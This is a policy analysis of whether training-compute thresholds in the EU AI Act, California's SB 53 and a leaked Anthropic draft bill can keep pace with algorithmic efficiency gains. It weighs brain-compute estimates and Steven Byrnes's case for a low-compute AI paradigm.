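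Scher's figure of 60 is an estimate of *catch-up* progress, meaning how quickly other developers match a capability that a leading model has already reached. Catching up is easier than leading because the follower knows that the goal is possible, can often read about the methods, and may be able to train on text generated by the leading model. A g measured this way is bound to exceed one measured on text prediction alone.

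The catch-up rate matters more to a lawmaker worried about missed models, because a threshold fails once anyone can match a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold, by any method. But it is hard to believe that a rate of 60 could last long. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP has been law since August 2024. If g had been 60 ever since, a developer could now match a 10^25 FLOP model from August 2024 with about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 20 days on a single H100. At g = 3, matching it would take about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 800 H100s for a month, which is still well below the threshold.

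Ho and colleagues' measure can also understate progress, because it tracks how well models predict text and misses some of the improvement from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss measures the raw pretrained model, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve science problems or write code.

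### Is g rising?

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, all measured on the same test set of its own code, which it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), researchers at the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

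We can't conclude that g has risen sevenfold, because loss falls when a developer uses more compute as well as when it finds better algorithms, and nobody can separate the two without knowing the compute behind each model. A straight line through a handful of recent models is also a weak basis for a trend. Still, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member, who posts under the name Tenobrus, as writing that "one very large component" of the acceleration in AI research appeared to be gains in compute efficiency.

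Executives at two leading AI companies think algorithms could start improving faster. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries, according to Lorica. IT之家 reported that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, in his disclosure about the company's training compute, said many recent gains had come from algorithms. He also said capability could advance faster as AI takes over more algorithmic research, even if training runs do not grow much.

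Both companies have an interest in making progress sound quick, but the drift formula shows why lawmakers should plan for the possibility that it accelerates. Suppose g is 3 this year, 10 next year and 30 the year after. By the end of the third year, the compute needed for a given capability has fallen 900-fold, compared with 27-fold at a steady g of 3. Acceleration has little effect on the time needed to close the first tenfold gap, which falls from 2.1 years to about 1.5. It has a much larger effect on the longer gaps, which keep small developers outside regulation and spare regulators from having to monitor them.

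A threshold could itself speed up the search for better algorithms. Lorica notes that Anthropic has raised this concern about proposals to limit pretraining. Laboratories held at a limit would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could use the wait to look for better ways to train. California and the EU count reinforcement learning toward the total, which removes the incentive to shift work there, but no way of counting compute removes the incentive to look for better training methods. A reporting rule gives developers much less reason to economise on compute than a ban would, because staying under the threshold saves them only some paperwork.

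### The richest developers get there first

Better algorithms help every developer at once. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe two effects of this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Under the *access effect*, more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance over time. Under the *performance effect*, each developer gets a better model for the same money, so those with the largest budgets keep moving ahead. Large investors therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and smaller developers reach them later.

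Under the drift formula, a developer with one-hundredth of another's compute and the same methods reaches a given capability log(100) / log(g) years later. That delay is 4.2 years at g = 3, two years at g = 10 and about 13 months at g = 60.

This is the best argument for keeping a high threshold even while algorithms improve. If the performance effect holds, the first model with a new dangerous ability will be very expensive and will exceed the threshold. The regulator then learns of the danger from the leading developer and has a year or more to prepare before smaller developers can reproduce the ability. Pilz, Heim and Brown likewise want large developers to evaluate their models and share what they find, and governments to use the time to build defences against capabilities that will spread.

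The argument assumes that the leading companies use the most compute. McCandlish weakens it when he says that some models below 10^26 FLOP advanced the frontier. A company that is well ahead in algorithms can reach a new capability first without using the most compute. Its rivals may not know its methods, so g differs from one company to another. A regulator therefore cannot work out how much compute a capability needs from how much the least efficient developers use.

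The warning is also temporary. Once a dangerous model exists, the access effect keeps putting its capabilities within reach of more developers, whether or not the regulator has used the time. Barnett writes that a government can at first respond to better algorithms by lowering the threshold, but that developers can later train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer graphics card were enough, he thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

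### Sara Hooker's case against a hard-coded number

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, concluded in 2024 that governments should not write fixed compute thresholds into law. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) presents her case to policymakers. It challenges two inferences behind thresholds, from compute to capability and from capability to risk.

The primer lists ways to improve a model with little or no extra training compute. Developers can remove duplicates and low-quality text from the training data. They can fine-tune a model to follow instructions, train it on the outputs of a better model, or give it tools and documents to consult. New designs can also greatly improve performance, as convolutional networks did for image recognition in 2012 and the transformer did for language after 2017. The primer also cites research in which performance got worse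 as training compute rose.

Its examples vary in strength. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a program to recognise cats, and a year later another team did it with two cores and four GPUs, the type of chip that now trains most AI. But GPUs do far more arithmetic per second than ordinary cores, so the second team may have needed a similar number of operations (FLOP). If so, a law that counts operations would have treated the two systems alike.

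The comparisons between language models are more telling. Meta's Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, and Cohere's own 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 beat the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. But the difference in parameters between Llama and Falcon overstates the difference in compute, because Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, Llama took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Falcon about 4 × 10^24. Falcon therefore had more than twenty times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute. Still, Falcon came out just seven months earlier, so even a fivefold reduction in compute supports Hooker's point that the relationship changes quickly.

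On the second link, the primer argues that risk depends on things training compute does not measure, such as what the training data contained, where people use the model, and how much work went into making it safe. It compares compute thresholds with those in fields where good evidence clearly links the measure to the harm, such as birth weight in medicine and the distance between aircraft and obstacles near airports.

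The primer's comparison with birth weight can be taken further. Doctors give closer attention to babies born under 2,500 grams, although many of them are healthy and some heavier babies are ill. Heim and Koessler want a compute threshold to work as the same kind of initial filter, which can be useful even if compute is only loosely connected to risk. Unlike the birth-weight cutoff, however, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP will mean something different in ten years, because better algorithms will let developers train more capable models with the same compute.

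The two sides propose overlapping remedies. The primer recommends "dynamic rather than static thresholds", clearer rules for counting FLOP, and additional ways of choosing which models to examine. Heim and Koessler also expect regulators to adjust the threshold and to rely on tests for the final decision. The two sides still disagree mostly about whether institutions will revise the threshold in time for it to work as a filter. Hooker's side doubts that hard-coded numbers allow for this.

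One of the primer's complaints is already out of date. In July 2024 it objected that existing models were unlikely to reach the thresholds, so present risks would go unexamined. Less than two years later, according to Bertuzzi, tens of models were about to pass the EU's threshold. The main European duties were not yet enforceable at that point.

### How quickly can a law change its number?

The EU has the most direct method of updating its threshold. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including advances such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a *delegated act*, a measure it adopts itself but that the European Parliament or the Council of national governments can veto. They have three months to object, and either can extend the deadline by another three. By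 27 July 2026, when the amended Act took effect, the Commission had not used this power to change the 10^25 figure.

The wording also doesn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since a dangerous model needs less compute. But training runs keep getting larger, so a threshold meant to single out the most advanced models has to rise. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months while the legal threshold has not changed. Ansari also reports that Erben and colleagues recommend that the EU raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically, and that Article 51(3) has no formula for adjusting it automatically.

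Anthropic wants a threshold of 10^25 operations for large American developers because California's higher threshold misses strong models. Erben and colleagues want to raise Europe's threshold to 10^26 because the current one covers ordinary models. The proposals conflict less than they seem to, since they address problems with different laws.

There is also a case for leaving the threshold unchanged. Bertuzzi describes the issue as a test of how a regulator's ability to adapt fits with legal predictability. Developers plan training runs months ahead, and a change during a run could give them duties they did not budget for.

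California moves more slowly. Its Department of Technology can only recommend changes to SB 53's definitions, and the legislature has to adopt them. California statutes usually take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass, so a change recommended at the start of 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028 at the earliest, unless legislators passed it as an urgency measure.

The table shows how far the compute needed for a given capability falls during each of these delays. The last row counts from August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force, to December 2026.

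| Delay | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months: the longest period for objecting to an EU delegated act | 1.7-fold | 3.2-fold | 8-fold |
| One year: a California recommendation becoming law | 3-fold | 10-fold | 60-fold |
| Two years and four months: the age of the EU's number | 13-fold | 220-fold | 15,000-fold |

If g is close to 3, an annual review is adequate, because a legislature could set the threshold three times lower than it thinks necessary and remain covered until the next revision. At g = 10 it would need a tenfold margin, the same as the gap between California's threshold and the EU's. At 60, no annual process could keep up, and a threshold with enough margin would cover university laboratories. The EU could keep pace at the lower rates if the Commission used its power regularly. So far the delay has come from the Commission's reluctance to act, with the legal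 procedure accounting for only a few months.

An automatic formula would avoid the delay, but lawmakers would have to write a value of g into it. A threshold that started at 10^25 FLOP and fell by a factor of 3 each year would be about 10^24 after two years. If it fell by a factor of 60 each year, it would be about 3 × 10^21, an amount of compute three H100s can perform in a month. The estimates disagree too much for a legislature to commit to either. It could instead require an official body to publish an estimate of g each year and adjust the threshold accordingly, which would at least leave the dispute over g to people who can check the evidence.

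Britain has avoided the problem because it has no statutory compute threshold. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with the companies. Ansari observes that this arrangement cannot go out of date the way a threshold can, but it lasts only as long as the companies keep taking part.

Barnett considers the more drastic option of slowing g itself. He analyses a proposed international agreement under which states would ban training above a certain compute threshold and restrict research that weakens the ban, including research that makes AI more capable in general. He thinks governments would need some such restriction to hold back AI progress for more than a few months. Inspectors could track the relatively small number of researchers able to advance the frontier and interview them regularly. The scheme would fail if researchers moved to uncooperative countries,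 and it would be far weaker once AI systems did the research themselves. He considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. No law in force attempts anything similar, and for a rule that only asks developers to publish and report, the burden of policing research would far outweigh the harm of occasionally missing a model.

### The dispute over 10^25 in Washington

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) recommended that the US government regulate developers that use more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic also accepted that the FLOP needed for a dangerous model may fall, in which case it "may make sense" to add a threshold based on capabilities.

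Anthropic then turned these ideas into legislative language and gave it to a few congressional offices. *Politico* published the draft on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, confirmed the draft's origin. According to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026), the Commerce Department would regulate the most powerful models, outside evaluators would grade them every 180 days, and a federal court could suspend a model for an initial 45 days. The draft would define a *frontier model* as a foundation model trained with more than 10^25 operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

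David Sacks, a technology investor and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected within a day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes the start of his post, where he accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable if Congress limited them to true frontier companies. He said the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that 10^25 is about a hundred times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, and that compliance costs would hurt smaller developers most and so favour the richest laboratories.

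The usual reply is that small firms would be exempt. Newcomer, a newsletter about start-ups and venture capital, quotes the framework's revenue and spending tests and remarks that the companies covered would hardly be small family businesses. A 10^25 run costs about $10 million, and the framework would apply only to firms that spend a hundred times that on AI research every year or earn $500 million from AI.

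But this reply fits the June framework better than the leaked bill. In Rijo's account, the draft has two tiers and a $500 million revenue test, yet it defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^25 operations. That would include a start-up, whatever its revenue. California's law has the same structure with a compute threshold ten times higher, and its duties on smaller firms are light. Sacks is right that the draft would cover smaller firms than Anthropic's framework did, and his word "eventually" is fair too, because a 10^25 run gets cheaper as chips improve. How much the draft would hurt a start-up depends on how heavy the lower tier's duties are.

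Sacks's comparison with 10^27 is weaker. McCandlish says some of Anthropic's frontier models were trained with less than ten times the compute of the proposed threshold, so a threshold near 10^27 would miss them. Large runs like the one Anthropic plans for January may reach that level, but capable models already exist far below it. According to IT之家, McCandlish also said the company considers the lower threshold reasonable even though it would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. This partly answers the charge that Anthropic wants to burden its rivals, but a company worth as much as Anthropic can absorb compliance costs more easily than a smaller competitor above the revenue test.

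Sacks has also objected to this kind of regulation more generally. In August, he warned that Anthropic's approach would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and handicap the United States against China (Fortune, 2026). *Fortune*'s columnist replied that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. This shows that regulated industries can stay competitive, but those restaurants do not compete with Chinese ones, so the example does not address his concern about China. The framework itself better addresses the worry about queues, because developers would publish test results when they release a model and engage outside evaluators regularly, without every release having to wait for official approval. A queue could still form if Congress required more evaluations than qualified evaluators could carry out, and Anthropic concedes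 that a mature profession of evaluators does not yet exist.

Safety advocates attacked the draft from the other side, though the threshold was not their main complaint. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, and arguably made it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise the text. Cimino offered to reconsider the "risk thresholds", meaning the amount of harm that counts as catastrophic, which the draft copied from California law, rather than the number of FLOP.

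The draft would stop states from imposing their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation, a provision that drew criticism from safety advocates. If Congress passed it with a threshold of 10^25, California could no longer lower its own threshold as algorithms improved, and only the federal government could make corrections. At g = 10, a federal threshold left unchanged for three years would be out of date by a factor of 1,000. The annual review in Anthropic's framework would then be the main safeguard, and it would work only if the agency had the authority to change the criteria as well as examine them.

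The revenue and spending tests will also become outdated. They address Sacks's objection by exempting small firms, which is sensible while only rich companies can reach dangerous capabilities. Under the access effect, smaller firms reach them later. Suppose one developer can afford 10^25 FLOP and the leader uses 1.5 × 10^27, with the same methods. The smaller developer would match the leader's model after 4.6 years if g is 3 and after 15 months if g is 60. From then on, a company with a few million dollars in revenue could train an equally dangerous model and remain outside Anthropic's framework, even if it used more than 10^25 FLOP.

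## What if dangerous AI could be trained with a thousandth of the compute?

If algorithms became ten times more efficient every year, training a model to a given capability would take a thousandth of the compute after three years. A single discovery could bring the same reduction at once. Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic trained Fable 5.0 with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A hundred H100s could complete a thousandth of that, 3 × 10^23 FLOP, in about three months. No law in force would presume that the resulting model was dangerous.

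Nobody has trained such a model. But the human brain is a general learner that needs far less data than a language model, and it may need far less computation too.

### Why Steven Byrnes expects a low-compute paradigm

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes, who researches how to make brain-like AI safe, argues that language models will never become *superintelligence*, meaning AI that works things out far better and faster than people in nearly every field. He expects superintelligence to come from a different learning algorithm, and he guesses that training it to human level will take about a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. OpenAI trained GPT-4 around that time with an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so Byrnes's figure is about 2 × 10^22. He estimates that more than 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance disagree with him and expect language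 models to develop smoothly into superintelligence.

His main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million similar repeating units, and Byrnes regards it as one learning algorithm that starts out nearly blank. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the human genome, which is small, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people. Yet people used the same brain design to invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that there is a fairly simple method of general learning that nobody has worked out.

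A simple method may still need a lot of compute. Byrnes points out that the transformer and the older LSTM follow different scaling laws, so a new kind of algorithm may not follow the transformer's. He also thinks language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them strong quickly but limits them to roughly what people already know. He expects a brain-like system to learn more like DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself. Such a system needs a lot of training to reach the level of a skilled human, but little more to surpass it.

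He therefore forecasts a transition that would give regulators very little time. He thinks that once the algorithm does anything that looks like general intelligence, reaching superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most two years. Developers may not release the early versions, since they won't need customers' money to pay for compute. Tens of thousands of people and organisations could then afford to train such an AI. He estimates that the algorithm will be discovered in 5 to 25 years, but says that nobody really knows.

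The brain is good evidence that a learner of this kind can exist, but weaker evidence that programmers will find the method or that it will run efficiently on chips built for other arithmetic. One reader of the LessWrong edition of *Foom and Doom 1* thought it contradictory to use the brain, which is messier than a language model, as proof of something simpler than a language model. Another cited Beren Millidge, a neuroscientist who thinks machine learning has already discovered much of how the cortex works. This second reader also noted that several newer designs match the transformer without clearly beating it, and concluded that most gains come from scale. Someone else replied that the designs may have the same limit because they take a similar approach.

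### How much computation goes into raising a person?

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, estimated how many FLOP per second would be enough to do any mental task a human brain can do. He did the work for the foundation then called Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts.

The method he trusts most counts signals. A brain has about 10^11 neurons, joined at 10^14 to 10^15 connections called *synapses*. On the estimates Carlsmith finds most plausible, each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each signal:

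10^13 to 10^15 signals per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per signal = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second

He thinks this range also plausibly covers what the brain does to learn. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough.

Multiplying the compute per second needed to run a brain by the time a person spends learning gives an estimate of the compute needed to train one. Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP per second, the total is about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The table shows the totals across Carlsmith's range and the number of H100s that could complete each in three months.

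| FLOP per second | Twenty years of learning | H100s for three months | Above 10^23? | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 6 × 10^21 | 2 | No | No | No |
| 10^14 | 6 × 10^22 | 20 | No | No | No |
| 10^15 | 6 × 10^23 | 200 | Yes | No | No |
| 10^16 | 6 × 10^24 | 2,000 | Yes | No | No |
| 10^17 | 6 × 10^25 | 20,000 | Yes | Yes | No |

No estimate in the range reaches the 10^26 FLOP threshold used by California and South Korea. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which Anthropic also wants in federal law, would cover the model only if a brain needed more than about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second, sixteen times Carlsmith's central estimate.

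The central estimate does exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, so a model that could generate language would probably count as general-purpose in Europe. But the Commission would not learn from the required paperwork that the model was dangerous. President Biden's order would not have helped either, because 200 H100s are rated at about 2 × 10^17 operations per second, and companies only had to report clusters at least 500 times that size.

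At chip prices that make a 10^26 FLOP run cost $100 million, the central estimate comes to about $600,000. One of Byrnes's LessWrong readers made a similar estimate, putting a human lifetime of learning at 3 × 10^23 FLOP and $200,000, and expected the cost to fall to about $30,000 within five years.

### How far off could the estimate be?

Carlsmith compares his task to working out how many bricks a new bridge needs by counting the bricks in an old one. That many bricks would be enough, but fewer might do. He also warns that neuroscientists can't reliably measure how a neuron turns incoming signals into outgoing ones in a living, behaving animal, so nobody knows how much detail a model has to include.

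Some evidence suggests much higher numbers. Scaling up from neural networks that predict the retina's output gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP per second for the whole brain, and one very detailed model of neuron behaviour could imply about 10^21. At 10^21, twenty years of learning would take 6 × 10^29 FLOP, about 400 times Nesov's estimate for the run that Anthropic has planned for January 2027. Carlsmith thinks there is a less than 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10^21 FLOP per second. Overall, he finds the arguments for estimates below his range more persuasive than those for estimates above it.

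Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, gives a lower estimate. He starts from the low end of Carlsmith's figures and argues that nobody would need to imitate individual neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator that multiplies them. By analogy, he thinks programmers who understood the brain's algorithm could write it directly for computer chips and might save a factor of 100, but he admits he gives no justification for that number. He settles on 10^14 FLOP per second as a very conservative upper bound, about what one high-end gaming graphics card of 2023 can deliver.

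On that bound, a human brain performs 6 × 10^22 FLOP while growing up, which is below every threshold in the table. Byrnes's later forecast is lower still. He imagines researchers training a brain-like system on about ten H100s in a couple of weeks, which is about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. Ten H100s would need six months to perform 6 × 10^22 FLOP, so his forecast requires the true requirement to be about a thirteenth of his upper bound.

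The weakest step is multiplying by twenty years, which assumes that the software learns as efficiently as a child. Carlsmith stresses that training a system is a further challenge beyond running it. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, trained on about five million games. If a strong human player plays 50,000 games, the program needed a hundred times as many, although it also became better than any human. A hundredfold penalty would raise the central estimate to 6 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold and below California's.

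A reader of the Alignment Forum copy of Byrnes's 2023 post objected that graphics cards reach their rated speed only on dense blocks of arithmetic, while brain activity is sparse, with most synapses idle at any moment. If a chip had to update all 10^14 synapses a hundred times a second, whether or not a signal had arrived, that would take 10^16 FLOP per second. Twenty years of learning would then take 6 × 10^24 FLOP, not far below the EU's threshold.

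Memory is a separate problem. If each of 100 trillion synapses needs one byte, the model would take up 100 terabytes, and holding it would require about 1,250 H100s. Jacob Cannell, who has written at length on brain efficiency, also thinks training would take about 1,000 graphics cards rather than one because of memory. Byrnes replies that synapses mostly calculate rather than store, and that an adult brain holds perhaps 10 gigabytes of learned information. He raised this estimate to 100 gigabytes in 2024, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised some 9,000 books. A gaming card's memory could not hold 100 gigabytes, but Byrnes stands by his conclusion.

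The disagreement about memory matters more for detecting the hardware than for enforcing a law that counts FLOP. A developer might need 1,250 H100s instead of 200 because of memory, but the number of operations would stay the same.

### Would the first version be cheap?

The central estimate describes software that learns as efficiently as a brain. The first version that works will probably be less efficient, and if it is inefficient enough, its training compute will cross the thresholds. Training would reach 10^25 FLOP at 16 times the central estimate and 10^26 at 160 times. Much of the argument between Byrnes and his critics can therefore be framed as a disagreement about how large that multiple would be.

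A newborn's brain is the product of an evolutionary search that ran for hundreds of millions of years, and developers may need compute for some equivalent of that search. One of Byrnes's LessWrong readers asked why anyone should count a single lifetime instead of something closer to evolution's total. The person he was arguing with agreed that both deserved some weight, but gave less to evolution because it searches so inefficiently. The first reader answered that evolution also had far more data. Byrnes accepts that evolution tuned the brain's wiring and settings, but he thinks a small team could find good values by trial and error, because the genome can hold only a limited amount of detail.

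Trial and error also uses compute. If the team needed 160 full-length trials, the search would use about 10^26 FLOP in total. The thresholds might still miss it, because estimates of training compute usually leave out trial runs, and neither the EU's recitals nor California's statute lists them as compute to count. The developer could record only the final run, at 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Anyone who later copied the settings would not have to repeat the search.

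Another objection is that researchers find good algorithms by running large experiments. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* builds on the work of Gundlach and colleagues, who traced most past efficiency gains to a few methods that help more as training runs grow. In their experiments, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 28 times at 10^17, and they extrapolate to 91 times at the scale where Google introduced it in 2017. They estimate that algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025, but that the gain would have been only 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI similarly observes in *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* that the most useful innovations from DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for getting strong models out of limited hardware, work best at scale. Whitfill,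 Snodin and Becker (2025) assume in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that spending on compute drives algorithmic progress, so their forecasting model isn't independent evidence for the link.

This history is only partly reassuring. The transformer already had a sixfold advantage at 10^15 FLOP, which one H100 performs in under three seconds. A student with one chip could therefore have discovered that it was better, though not how much its advantage would grow with more compute. The record also consists of methods that companies with large clusters adopted for language models, so an algorithm that worked best on a small cluster would probably be missing from it.

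Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, gave the most detailed reply to Byrnes in a comment on the original post. He expects weaker versions of any new paradigm to come first, and expects developers to combine them with language models, which would make the transition more gradual. He thinks the new method might start out needing a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, and that closing this gap would take a while. He expects that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

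If training took a thousand times more compute than the central estimate, it would need 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above every threshold. A thousand times Byrnes's own guess of 2 × 10^22 is 2 × 10^25, which is above Europe's threshold but below California's. The protection at 6 × 10^26 would not last, because a sixfold reduction in compute would bring the method down to California's threshold and a sixtyfold reduction to Europe's.

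Byrnes answered at greater length in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He thinks researchers usually get close to the best possible efficiency soon after a method appears, which would leave no long inefficient phase for regulators to notice. As a check he uses nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and cost about 600 times less to train. He attributes roughly 6-fold of the saving to cheaper hardware, 8-fold to better data, 5-fold to better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold to engineering. He expects a method that won't depend on training data, so only the last two would carry over, for a combined saving of about 12-fold. A first version 12 times less efficient than the central estimate would take about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold.

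Byrnes calls the history of language models weak evidence either way and says he has no experience training them. The nanochat figures are rough guesses, and 12 is close enough to 16 that a small error would move the result across the line. Greenblatt's thousandfold figure is also a guess. The two figures do show that California's threshold has little margin. It would cover the first version only if the method started out more than a hundred times worse than a brain.

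Large developers might also find the algorithm first because they can run the most AI. Byrnes predicts that current kinds of AI will help find the new paradigm only in the way that search engines and programming tools do. If he is wrong and AI systems do much of the searching, these developers would have the best chance of finding the algorithm, and they already train models above the thresholds.

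### If the method keeps improving with scale

If someone finds a method that trains human-level AI with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the method keeps improving with more compute, developers with large clusters would want to use all of their compute. Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in compute improved DeepMind's Go programs by two to four standard deviations of human playing strength, and that going from a skilled human to far beyond the best one would take 30 to 300 times the compute. For AI in general, he expects a smaller gain at the level of top human experts, about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. A run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 160 times the compute of the central estimate, so even at the lower rate it could produce a much more capable AI.

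The thresholds would catch those runs. A company with 32,000 H100s would pass 10^25 FLOP after nine days and 10^26 after three months. European providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, so the Commission could hear of the run near its start, before the most capable version existed.

California would learn of such a system later, if at all. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a frontier model, and Byrnes thinks developers may not deploy these systems. Large developers would still have to send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. But the law covers only *foundation models*, which it defines partly by their training on a broad data set. Byrnes expects these systems to learn mostly from their own experience, so they might not meet the definition. In that case, they would not count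 as frontier models in California even if their training used 10^27 FLOP.

The thresholds would miss anyone who trained the human-level version and stopped there. They would also miss the large companies' human-level versions, because developers try a method at small scale before using 10^26 FLOP on it. Regulators would get no warning of the human-level system and a few weeks' or months' warning of the superhuman one. If Greenblatt is right that early versions will be inefficient, the human-level model would instead appear first on a large cluster, and regulators would have perhaps a year or more before small developers could copy it.

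Byrnes doubts that the most capable developers would use that year to build defences. In his 2023 post he argues that an AI able to engineer a pandemic is dangerous even if responsible companies have far more capable ones. He adds that clever people in powerful institutions have not managed to stop risky research on viruses.

### If the method levels off at low compute

Now suppose that compute beyond about 10^24 FLOP adds almost no capability. Developers have no reason to train larger models, so no dangerous model crosses the thresholds. The thresholds still cover large language models, which are weaker in this scenario, and their developers still write safety frameworks. California's law requires nothing of the tens of thousands of potential developers Byrnes describes, and European law requires at most some documentation.

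Lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^23 FLOP would cover the new models, but it would also cover a very large number of ordinary ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, a small model from 2024, took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Regulators would have to pick out the dangerous systems, and the FLOP count would not help them do so.

The European law would still apply, since on a plain reading developers must report high-impact capabilities at any FLOP count. But in practice the first warning would come from a publication, a product or an accident, and by then others could already be copying the method.

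A hard ceiling on ability is the least likely of these outcomes. Byrnes himself lists ways to improve on a human brain, such as adding neurons, running faster and making copies that share what they learn. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2*, a LessWrong post that opposes his kind of forecast, treats intelligence as something that uses up compute in predictable ways, which also implies that more compute would keep helping. Greenblatt's figures for Go suggest the same.

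But thresholds could fail in much the same way without a true ceiling. The small version might already be dangerous enough. Or the method might be hard to spread over thousands of chips, so that a large cluster would train many separate learners instead of a better one. Byrnes suggests in the 2023 post that a university group or start-up would probably bring its discovery to human level on the hardware it had before doing the engineering needed for a giant cluster.

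A system that kept learning after release could cross a training-compute threshold when it was already in use. One copy running at 10^15 FLOP per second would add about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, and would need about 300 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. A thousand copies that pooled their learning would get there in less than four months. This compute would count only if regulators treated learning after release as training. California's phrase "other material modifications" might cover it, but even then the state would count the compute months after people began using the model.

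### If only one small group knows the method

The top of Byrnes's range for the remaining research is thirty person-years, or ten people working for three years. A group that size could rent 200 H100s without attracting attention, and it would fall below the thresholds for a frontier developer in California's law and Anthropic's proposed federal one.

Regulators might not know what to look for even if they knew the group existed. Byrnes thinks that shortly before superintelligence the algorithm will look like any other minor branch of AI research, with some enthusiasts and a few niche uses. His zero to two years of warning is therefore the time the group would have. A government would have that time only if the group, or someone inside it, told the government. The group could ignore the EU's duty to report a model with high-impact capabilities as easily as many developers could.

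Byrnes thinks deliberate caution would be possible only if a single group were well ahead and kept the algorithm secret, so that it could use its lead for testing. He expects this to provide months of extra time at best. Secrecy would also prevent outside researchers from checking the group's safety work and leave the group to decide alone how much risk was acceptable.

Even if the group worked inside a large AI company, the safety framework that SB 53 requires could leave out a secret project that used a few hundred chips, though the company might include it voluntarily. Staff who already handled incident reports would at least know whom to call.

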